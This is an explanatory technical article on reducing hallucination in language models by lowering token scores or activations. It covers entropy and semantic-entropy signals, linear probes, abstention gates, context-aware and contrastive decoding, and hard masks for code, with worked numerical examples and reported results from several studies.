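# Reducing hallucination by suppressing tokens or activations: how it works, how it fails and what it does to the output

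## What is suppressed, and at which point of generation?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that a fluent and confident output can still be wrong because the model predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or if the source or image given to the model does not support it.

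That definition covers two different faults. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), following a survey by Huang and colleagues, separates factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the supplied context or instructions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example of a factuality error in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know. For an example of a faithfulness error, suppose a user pastes in an article that gives only the season in which a bridge opened, and the model writes in its summary that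 the bridge opened on 12 April. The summary is unfaithful even if the date is correct, because the article does not support it.

Suppression methods try to reduce hallucination while the model is generating text. They lower the score of a candidate token or shrink some of the activations inside the network, and leave the network's learned parameters (its weights) unchanged.

### From prompt to token

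Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. A transformer model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position rather than replacing it, so the running vector is called the "residual stream".

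Attention heads and feed-forward sublayers (also called MLP sublayers) both add to the stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. For example, at the end of "The capital of Australia is", a head can carry over what the network has computed at "Australia". Feed-forward sublayers work on one position at a time. Each sublayer contains thousands of neurons, units that respond more or less strongly to patterns in the vector, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its response. The intermediate numbers that heads and neurons produce are the model's activations.

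After the last layer the model scores every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, the score of token *t* is

$$z_t = u_t^\top r_L + b_t$$

where $r_L$ is the residual stream at the last position, $u_t$ is a stored vector for the token and $b_t$ is a constant, zero in models that have none. This raw score is the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

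$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

If a model's logits were 5 for "Canberra", 4 for "Sydney" and 2 for "Melbourne", and we ignored the rest of the vocabulary, softmax would give probabilities of about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would choose "Canberra". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so about one reply in four would name Sydney. The chosen token then joins the text, and the model repeats the whole computation for the next one. A wrong token therefore becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

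Lowering the logit of "Sydney" by 2 reduces its probability to about 4.5 per cent and raises that of "Canberra" to about 91. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the other tokens gain whatever "Sydney" loses. Here the gain goes mostly to the right answer because it was already ahead. If the question were about an obscure person's birthday and the model had no good support for any date, the same subtraction would mainly move probability from one wrong date to others.

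The logits for a model's first token largely predict whether it will attempt an answer. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin by taking the highest logit among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracting the highest among tokens that begin a deferral, such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". They tested ten open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6 per cent of cases. On questions with no supportable answer, the margin was still positive, favouring an answer, 27 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 11 per cent in a Qwen model of 9 billion parameters to 41 per cent in a Gemma model of 4 billion.

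Because every component adds to the residual stream, the margin is also the sum of contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward sublayers. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to 5.2 per cent of these components in the median model. The components that push the model towards answering act in earlier layers, while those that push it towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the earlier effect.

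### Why models guess

The tendency to answer has a statistical cause and, according to Kalai and colleagues, an institutional one. The statistical cause arises in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Any model that generates text can also serve as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges statements, minus two correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier does well and the model rarely misspells. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the bound is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once in the training text,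 the pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear many times.

The bound assumes a calibrated model, meaning roughly one whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Later training can and should break that match, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The institutional part of the argument is that later training has not eliminated hallucination because developers select models, data and methods by benchmark scores that reward guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Of ten influential evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing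 uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model first without a stated scoring rule, then with the rule that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should always make its best guess.

| Model and condition | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
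| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When no rule was stated, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it was wrong almost four times as often as GPT-5-mini. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess (last row), its correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so about nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. Its abstentions had been mostly well placed, but accuracy counts them all as failures.

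Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention loses none, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 75 per cent for a penalty of 3. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

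Benchmarks are probably not the only incentive to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points to training on human preferences, where annotators often favour a confident answer over a hedged one and the model learns to produce what they favour. The arithmetic of the incentive argument is hard to dispute, but the argument is less secure as an explanation of why present models hallucinate, since Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under each scoring rule and compare the results. Their more modest conclusion, that hallucinations are not inevitable, does not depend on that explanation. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a lay summary of the research, gives the reason: "because language models can abstain when uncertain."

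### Three places to intervene

A designer can try to reduce a trained model's hallucinations by changing its internal activations, its token scores, or the answer it has written.

The earliest point to intervene is while the network is still computing its activations. A method can shrink the output of chosen neurons or attention heads, or subtract a chosen direction from the residual stream, which changes the input to every later layer. Methods that act on token scores leave the network's computation alone and change the logits just before a token is chosen, by lowering some of them or removing tokens from the candidates. They can only reorder candidates the model has already scored, and they handle one token at a time, whereas a false claim usually runs over several. The latest point is after the model has written a sentence or a whole reply, when a method can judge the text and then pass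 it on, cut it or replace it with an abstention.

Some of these methods are always on. They make the same kind of correction at every token, whether or not anything is wrong, so they alter correct answers as well as false ones. Others are gated and act only when an evidence signal (a number that estimates how well the next token or the answer is supported) crosses a threshold. Gating can leave correct answers unchanged, but only to the extent that the signal separates them from false ones. When the signal wrongly marks a correct answer as unsupported, the method withholds it.

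Kalai and colleagues tested a simple gate of this kind on the same four frontier models. The model answers the question twice independently, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user receives the first answer; otherwise the model abstains. On SimpleQA, the gate reduced GPT-5's share of correct answers from 49 to 42 per cent and its share of wrong answers from about 44 to about 14 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the correct share fell from 37 to 34 per cent and the wrong share from about 30 to about 20 per cent. The study reports accuracy and accuracy minus errors, and the wrong shares given here are the difference between those two scores.

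A gate can also add very little to a plain instruction to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested the two together on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, using 50 questions. The instruction alone brought the hallucination rates of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate lowered the rate from 6 to 4 per cent, a difference of one answer.

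The main alternatives to suppression are retraining and retrieval. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts causes and remedies by whether they belong to the data, training or inference stage, where inference means running the finished model. Retraining belongs to the training stage and changes the model's weights, which affects every later answer. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and adds relevant documents to the prompt. Both can supply facts the model lacked, whereas suppression can only favour what the model already partly supports or stop it from answering.

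### What access each method needs

Changing activations requires running the model oneself, with access to its weights and code that can modify values inside its layers. Methods that rescore tokens need only the full list of logits at every step and control over which token comes next. A gate on the finished answer may need only the ability to send a prompt and read a reply, depending on the signal it uses. The two-answer gate ran entirely through a commercial interface, though the whole experiment cost about $2,800. Nguyen and colleagues also built a gate, a small classifier that decides whether the model should answer, and its decision accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the model's own margin. Their classifier reads activations, so it can only be used by someone with access to them.

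Outside developers can do some of this with OpenAI's commercial models. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, as it stood in November 2026, a developer can give chosen tokens a bias between −100 and 100. The system adds the bias to the logits before sampling, and a bias of −100 should ban the token. The developer can also request log-probabilities (the logarithms of the softmax values) for the tokens in the reply and for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

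That is enough for a crude form of suppression and for some evidence signals, but well short of what the rescoring methods require, because twenty candidates are a tiny fraction of the vocabulary. The developer also sets the bias once per request, before the model has written anything, so the bias cannot change when evidence is weak halfway through a sentence. For example, a ban on "Sydney" would remove the word from true sentences as well as false ones.

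Even these controls may be missing on the newest models. The same page warns that support for parameters differs by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and it refers readers to a separate guide for the current exceptions. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, listed token bias and log-probabilities as unsupported with reasoning models in July 2025. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message to the same effect for GPT-5 series models. A forum post is weak evidence of what is supported in late 2026, but the trend away from these controls seems clear enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the company's flagship, lists reasoning settings from low to max and none that turns reasoning off. OpenAI has also announced that it will shut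 down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older families without a reasoning phase, on 14 January 2027.

OpenAI has the weights of its own models, so it can use any of the methods on them. Outside researchers need open-weight models to alter activations or rescore the whole vocabulary, and most published experiments use such models.

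## How can a system tell that its evidence is weak?

A gate needs a number that tends to change when the model is about to state something false. During generation, the system has no verified fact to compare the claim with, so researchers use indirect signals. These measure how spread out the model's predictions are, how much they depend on the source, or whether the activations resemble those that accompanied known errors. Researchers usually evaluate a signal by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random false statement above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

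### Token probability and entropy

The cheapest signal is the probability *p* of the token the model has just chosen. Its negative logarithm, −log *p*, is zero for a token with probability 1 and grows as the token becomes less likely. Entropy takes in the rest of the distribution too:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. In the earlier example, with "Canberra" at 70.5 per cent, entropy is 0.71 in natural logarithms. A developer who receives only the top 20 log-probabilities can only approximate entropy.

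Entropy tends to rise where unsupported text begins. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, ran two summarisation models over 500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in which annotators had marked the words that the article did not support. For the stronger model, BART, entropy averaged 3.12 at the first token of an unsupported span and 2.39 at supported tokens. For the weaker model, the averages were 4.20 and 3.69. These gaps between averages are modest. Because the summaries were reference texts that came with the articles, the test measures how uncertain the models were at those words, not how often they would have written them.

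A system can intervene only when entropy exceeds a threshold, or it can intervene more strongly as entropy rises. *HAVE* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. It divides entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that the value runs from 0 to 1, and gives words from the source text a larger boost as that value rises.

### When the wording varies but the fact does not

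Several next tokens can be plausible for reasons that have nothing to do with the facts. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model begins with "Canberra" with probability 0.40, "The" with 0.35 and "It" with 0.25. Suppose also that it completes each opening in only one way: "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" or "It is Canberra". The entropy of the first token is

$$0.40 \times 0.92 + 0.35 \times 1.05 + 0.25 \times 1.39 \approx 1.08$$

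That entropy is higher than the 0.71 in the earlier example, where wrong cities held almost 30 per cent of the probability. A gate that withholds answers with an entropy above 1 would therefore block the reply that is certain to be right and allow the doubtful one.

Semantic entropy avoids this false alarm by measuring the spread over meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In the later version, the model answers the same question ten times with random sampling. A second language model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other, given the question. (Without the question, the single word "Canberra" would imply nothing.) The probability of a group, *P*(*c*), is the sum of the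 probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that the groups add up to one, and

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c) \log P(c)$$

In the example, all three wordings fall into one group, which has probability 1, so the semantic entropy is zero. If a provider does not reveal probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace *P*(*c*), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well. Seven answers naming Canberra and three naming Sydney would give an entropy of 0.61. The two-answer gate of Kalai and colleagues uses the same idea.

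Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Entropy calculated without grouping the sampled answers by meaning reached 0.691. One test question asked which construction sector includes refineries and power stations. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters repeatedly gave the industrial sector in different words, so plain entropy flagged the answer as likely wrong, while semantic entropy correctly did not.

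The grouping step can also raise false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the same model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The comparison treated these as different meanings, so semantic entropy flagged a correct answer. Long texts are harder to compare because a resampled sentence may cover a different topic, such as a person's family instead of their career. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy over the answers.

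A more serious limitation is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If it has learned a common misconception, ten samples will all repeat it and semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with the random seed.

Models can make confident errors even when they know the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then asked them again in prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The models got some of these wrong, in some cases with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues report rates of 9 to 43 per cent for these confident errors, which an entropy threshold would not catch.

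### Taking the source away

If the model is working from an article or an image, a system can check whether a token depends on it. Pointwise mutual information compares the token's log-probability with and without the source:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_t = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the source, $y_t$ the token and $y_{<t}$ the text written so far. Suppose the article says only that the bridge opened in spring. If "spring" has a probability of 0.60 with the article and 0.05 without it, its score is log 12, or about 2.5. If the "12" in "12 April" has a probability of 0.05 either way, its score is zero, because the article has no effect on it. "April" is a harder case because the word "spring" makes it more likely, so it would get a positive score although the article never names a month.

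Van der Poel and colleagues estimated the second term with a separate language model without access to the source article, and applied the correction only where entropy was high. In the weaker summariser, the average score fell by 0.50 for unsupported tokens and by 0.35 for supported ones. In BART, both averages fell by 0.07, and only the first tokens of unsupported spans had a larger drop, of 0.13. The signal seems to help mainly at the start of an unsupported span.

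For models that describe images, the equivalent is to run the same model again without the image, or with heavy noise added to it. *CRoPS* (2026) defines visual dependency as the distance between the probability distributions from the two runs. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) classifies each token as reliant on the image if heavy noise lowers its probability by at least 0.25, negatively related to the image if noise raises it by more than 0.25, and image-invariant otherwise.

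A statement that depends little on the image can still be true. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports an experiment on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Randomly deleting three quarters of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two smaller models only slightly, and two larger ones showed no steady decline. This suggests that models would still answer many questions correctly with much of the image removed, so a signal based on dependence on the image could wrongly mark those answers as fabrications. The experiment does not prove that the models ignored the image, because the remaining quarter of the tokens may still carry a coarse picture.

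Some methods use the model's attention instead of a second run. *PAS* (2025) scores each object by how much attention the model gives to its own earlier words, on the hypothesis that an object is probably hallucinated if the model drew on those words and not on the image. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this score mostly tracks how late in the caption the object appears. Models hallucinate more objects towards the end of a caption, so position alone reached an average AUROC of 0.80 across six models, compared with 0.81 for the attention score and 0.72 for token entropy.

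To separate position from content, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved the object earlier, and compared the effect with that of replacing them with uninformative text. In a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, position explained about 98 per cent of the resulting fall in the attention score. When a prompt changed where hallucinations occurred, methods that rely on position fell almost to chance.

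### Training a probe

A linear probe looks for signs of error in the model's hidden state, which is the residual stream at a given token and layer. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at token *i*, *w* and *b* are the learned weights and constant, and σ is the logistic function. Training requires many hidden states whose tokens are labelled false or supported. An optimiser adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the language model, until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The arithmetic is trivial, so most of the effort goes into getting reliable labels.

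In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) obtained labels for long answers by checking the entities in them (names, dates, places, quantities and citations). An entity has clear boundaries in the text, so its label can apply directly to its tokens. The team prompted five open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters for detailed answers on topics such as medicine, law, famous people and research literature. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then picked out the entities and marked each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and the team counted the last two as hallucinated.

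These labels are fairly noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50. When the team inserted 904 errors into rephrased Wikipedia passages, the pipeline caught 80.6 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities. Annotation cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the main training set.

Obeso and colleagues read the hidden state about 95 per cent of the way through the network's layers. They also had to allow for the fact that an error may occupy only part of an entity. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and training every token of the phrase towards "false" would teach the probe the wrong thing. Their loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, therefore has two parts:

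$$L = (1-\omega) \sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as a score moves away from its label *y*. The first sum covers single tokens, with a weight $a_i$ of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second covers whole entities *s* and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the token in each entity that most strongly indicates an error.

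A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices inserted into the model's layers, so it changes the model as well as reading it. When these changes were unconstrained, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9 to 63.4 per cent. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions kept the score at 71.2 per cent, with almost no loss in detection performance.

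LongFact and HealthBench require long answers, TriviaQA requires short ones, and MATH requires worked solutions. The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH. The AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B were as follows.

| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
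| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes outperform semantic entropy by a wide margin on long answers, but the comparison puts semantic entropy at some disadvantage. Obeso and colleagues resampled ten continuations from the point just before each entity, without the reconstructed questions that Farquhar and colleagues use to keep the samples on the same fact. On TriviaQA, they kept only questions that the model got right or wrong in all five attempts, which removes those it got right only some of the time.

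Token entropy did about as well as semantic entropy on most of these tests, probably because the team measured token entropy only on the tokens of the entity, where differences in phrasing matter less. In the smaller Llama model, it beat the linear probe on TriviaQA by 0.94 to 0.92.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many errors. With the threshold set to flag 10 per cent of supported entities, the LoRA probe on the 70-billion-parameter model caught 72 per cent of hallucinated entities on LongFact. The method can also miss a false relation between two real entities, since neither entity is invented.

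How well a probe works on new material depends on its training data. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC on short ones, but probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, however many examples they were trained on. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that a classifier on hidden states did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred better between models, losing only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on text from another model. This suggests that an open-weight model could monitor text from a closed one, although they tested only pairs of open-weight models.

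Given the captioning results, these probes may also rely on position, which was not among the baselines. Their good scores on medical answers and mathematics make it unlikely that they use position alone, but it could still contribute.

### Stopping when the probe fires

Obeso and colleagues then used the probe on SimpleQA to check the score of every token as the model wrote. If any score passed 0.5, the system stopped the model and returned an abstention. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

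| Model | Questions attempted | Correct, of those attempted | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 21.2% → 9.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 5.5% → 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 5.4% → 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 2.0% → 1.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 4.4% → 1.3% |

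For the largest model, wrong answers fell from about 55 to about 9.5 per cent of all questions. The gate did far better than abstaining at random, removing more than four fifths of the errors, but it also removed more than half of the correct answers. Qwen lost about 70 per cent of its correct answers, and almost nine in ten of its remaining answers were wrong. Obeso and colleagues call the trade-off impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness. A different threshold would change this trade-off but would not make the probe better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

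### Cost in forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the network, and writing an answer of *T* tokens takes about *T* passes. The signals differ mainly in how many extra passes they require.

| Signal | Passes for a *T*-token answer | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | *T* | Token probabilities |
| Linear probe | *T* | Activations and labelled training data |
| Pointwise mutual information | About 2*T* | A source or image to remove |
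| Semantic entropy, ten samples | About 11*T* | Up to 45 pairs of answers to compare |

In semantic entropy, comparing the sampled answers takes less computation than generating them. Kuhn and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the comparisons and found each one much faster than generating a single token with the main model. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. In long text, the computation grows with the number of facts. For a typical five-token entity, the version that Obeso and colleagues tested generates ten continuations of up to ten tokens, so a 1,000-token answer with 50 such entities could need another 5,000 forward passes.

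Several methods try to get the benefit of sampling with less computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy more efficiently. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), the training labels are "high" or "low" semantic entropy, so nobody has to check facts, and the probe needs only a single pass at run time. A probe trained on these labels will presumably also miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

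A system may be able to detect weak evidence without sampling or a probe. The first-token margin of Nguyen and colleagues separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.91. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the average and maximum token entropy of an answer into one score. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that draw several samples. These tests do not show whether the score would also work for long answers, where plain token entropy did poorly.

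## How are candidate tokens suppressed?

A system that detects weak evidence can change its output by adjusting the scores of candidate tokens. The bluntest method is to forbid some tokens altogether. Finer methods lower a token's score by an amount that depends on how much the source or image supports it, and some do this only when the model is uncertain.

### Forbidding tokens

A hard mask replaces the logit of each forbidden token with a very large negative number, so softmax gives that token a probability of almost zero. OpenAI's bias of −100 does this for a whole reply. A mask that changes from one token to the next requires a way to determine which tokens are impossible at each point.

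For computer code, that information often exists. A program can use only the functions and fields that someone has defined, and code editors have long listed them using static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, used these lists to restrict what a model could write.

In Java, a dot after an object is followed by the name of one of its fields or methods. When the model writes the dot, a separate program (the "monitor") works out the object's type from the whole project and its libraries, then looks up the names this type defines. Suppose it defines only "getName" and "getSize". The monitor masks "host", since neither name starts that way, and leaves the logit of "get" unchanged. If the model generates "get", the next token has to begin or complete "Name" or "Size".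 Once the model has written a full name and a symbol that ends it, such as an opening bracket, the monitor lifts the mask until the next dot.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the mask on 1,420 Java methods from 100 projects, all released after the models' training data ended. It raised the estimated chance that at least one of six attempts at a completion would compile from 60.0 to 73.0 per cent for SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and from 62.7 to 74.3 per cent for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which has 175 billion. In ten small examples, similar masks also enforced the right number of arguments or the right order of calls, for example by preventing reads from a closed file.

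These models are long out of date, but the results still show what a hard mask can do. SantaCoder's code compiled much more often, but its agreement with the sequence of names in the original code rose only from 38.1 to 40.7 per cent. The mask removes names that do not exist, so the model can still choose the wrong existing name.

A hard mask also depends on an accurate list of allowed names. Agrawal and colleagues warn that tools for analysing unfinished code use heuristics, which can suggest wrong names and leave out correct ones. If the list omits the right name, the model cannot write it, however high its logit. For most prose no such list exists, because no program can enumerate the true ways to finish "She was born in". Methods for prose therefore have to use the model's own scores.

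### Subtracting a run without the evidence

The previous section described how to compare a token's probability with and without the source. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, uses that comparison to choose the token. At each step, the system runs the model once with the source and once without it, then gives every token the score

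$$z = (1+a)\,z_{\text{with}} - a\,z_{\text{without}}$$

The constant *a* sets the strength, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

$$z = z_{\text{with}} + a\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}})$$

The formula takes each token's normal score and adds *a* times the amount by which the source raised that score. The difference in brackets is the pointwise mutual information from the previous section, plus a constant that is the same for every token and so cancels out in the softmax. If the source doesn't affect the next token, the two runs give the same scores and the formula changes nothing.

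Suppose a user supplies an article that gives a theatre's opening year as 1931, while the model's training text mostly gave 1948. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each year is a single token and that there are no other candidates.

| Token | With the source | Without the source | Score at *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2 × 3.0 − 1.0 = 5.0 |
| "1948" | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2 × 3.4 − 3.3 = 3.5 |

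Ordinary decoding gives "1931" a probability of 40 per cent, less than "1948", so greedy decoding would write "1948". The source raised the score of "1931" by 2.0 and that of "1948" by only 0.1, and the subtraction magnifies that difference, raising the probability of "1931" to 82 per cent. The calculation doesn't check which year is right, so a false date in the source would gain just as much.

Shi and colleagues used *a* = 0.5 for summaries and *a* = 1 where the source contradicted what the model had learned. One of their tests, NQ-Swap, pairs questions with documents in which researchers had replaced the correct answer with a random name. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave the document's answer 9.6 per cent of the time under ordinary decoding and 37.7 per cent with the subtraction. FLAN-T5, an instruction-trained model with 11 billion parameters, already followed the document 73.0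 per cent of the time and gained only 4.1 points. With the original documents, FLAN-T5 lost 3 points.

These are older results, and the largest gains were in models that made little use of the document to begin with. Tong and colleagues reproduce a comparison using Llama 2 and Mistral models in which context-aware decoding often did worse than greedy decoding.

Visual contrastive decoding applies the same subtraction to models that describe images. The weakened run receives the picture with heavy noise added (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Manifold Departure*). Suppose the model is about to mention a fork only because forks often lie beside plates. The noise hardly changes the score of "fork", so the subtraction gives it little or no boost. If the picture does show a fork, the noise hides it, which should lower the score of "fork" in the weakened run, and the subtraction then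 boosts the word.

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers" (Chuang et al., 2024), needs neither a source nor an image because it takes the weakened scores from an earlier layer of the normal run. It applies the calculation that produces the final logits to the residual stream at that layer. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there.

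The idea behind DoLa is that factual knowledge affects the scores mainly in later layers, while earlier ones favour words that are merely common in such a context. At each step, DoLa looks at several earlier layers and picks the one whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer. It then scores each token by

$$\log p_{\text{last}}(t) - \log p_{\text{early}}(t)$$

Suppose the chosen early layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 50 per cent and "Canberra" 10, and the last layer gives them 45 and 40. Greedy decoding would choose "Sydney". DoLa scores "Sydney" at log(0.45/0.50), or about −0.1, and "Canberra" at log(0.40/0.10), or about 1.4, so the model writes "Canberra". This depends on the right answer gaining more than the wrong one between the two layers. The method lowers the score of a correct answer that already has a high probability in the early layer.

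### When the subtraction promotes the wrong token

All three methods favour tokens that score higher in the normal run or layer than in the weakened one. But a correct token may not score higher if the model learned the fact thoroughly in training, because it will then predict the right word with or without the source. An unlikely word can also score much higher with the source and still be a poor choice.

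| Token | With the source | Without the source | Score at *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, learned in training | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Unlikely | 1.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |

With only these two candidates, ordinary decoding gives the correct token a probability of 88 per cent. The subtraction lowers this to 23 per cent, so greedy decoding picks the wrong token, which the unmodified model would not have done.

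Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned from text that bananas are yellow. This knowledge helps the model when the banana in the picture is yellow and misleads it only when the banana is blue, but a fixed subtraction weakens the knowledge in both cases. They report that visual contrastive decoding lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on all three parts of the POPE benchmark, including the part with randomly chosen objects, where what the model learned from text usually matches the image.

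The usual safeguard is a plausibility constraint, which Li and colleagues introduced with the original contrastive decoding in 2022. (Their weakened run was a much smaller model.) The constraint keeps a token only if its probability in the normal run is at least a fraction *c* of the top token's:

$$p_{\text{with}}(t) \ge c \cdot \max_s p_{\text{with}}(s)$$

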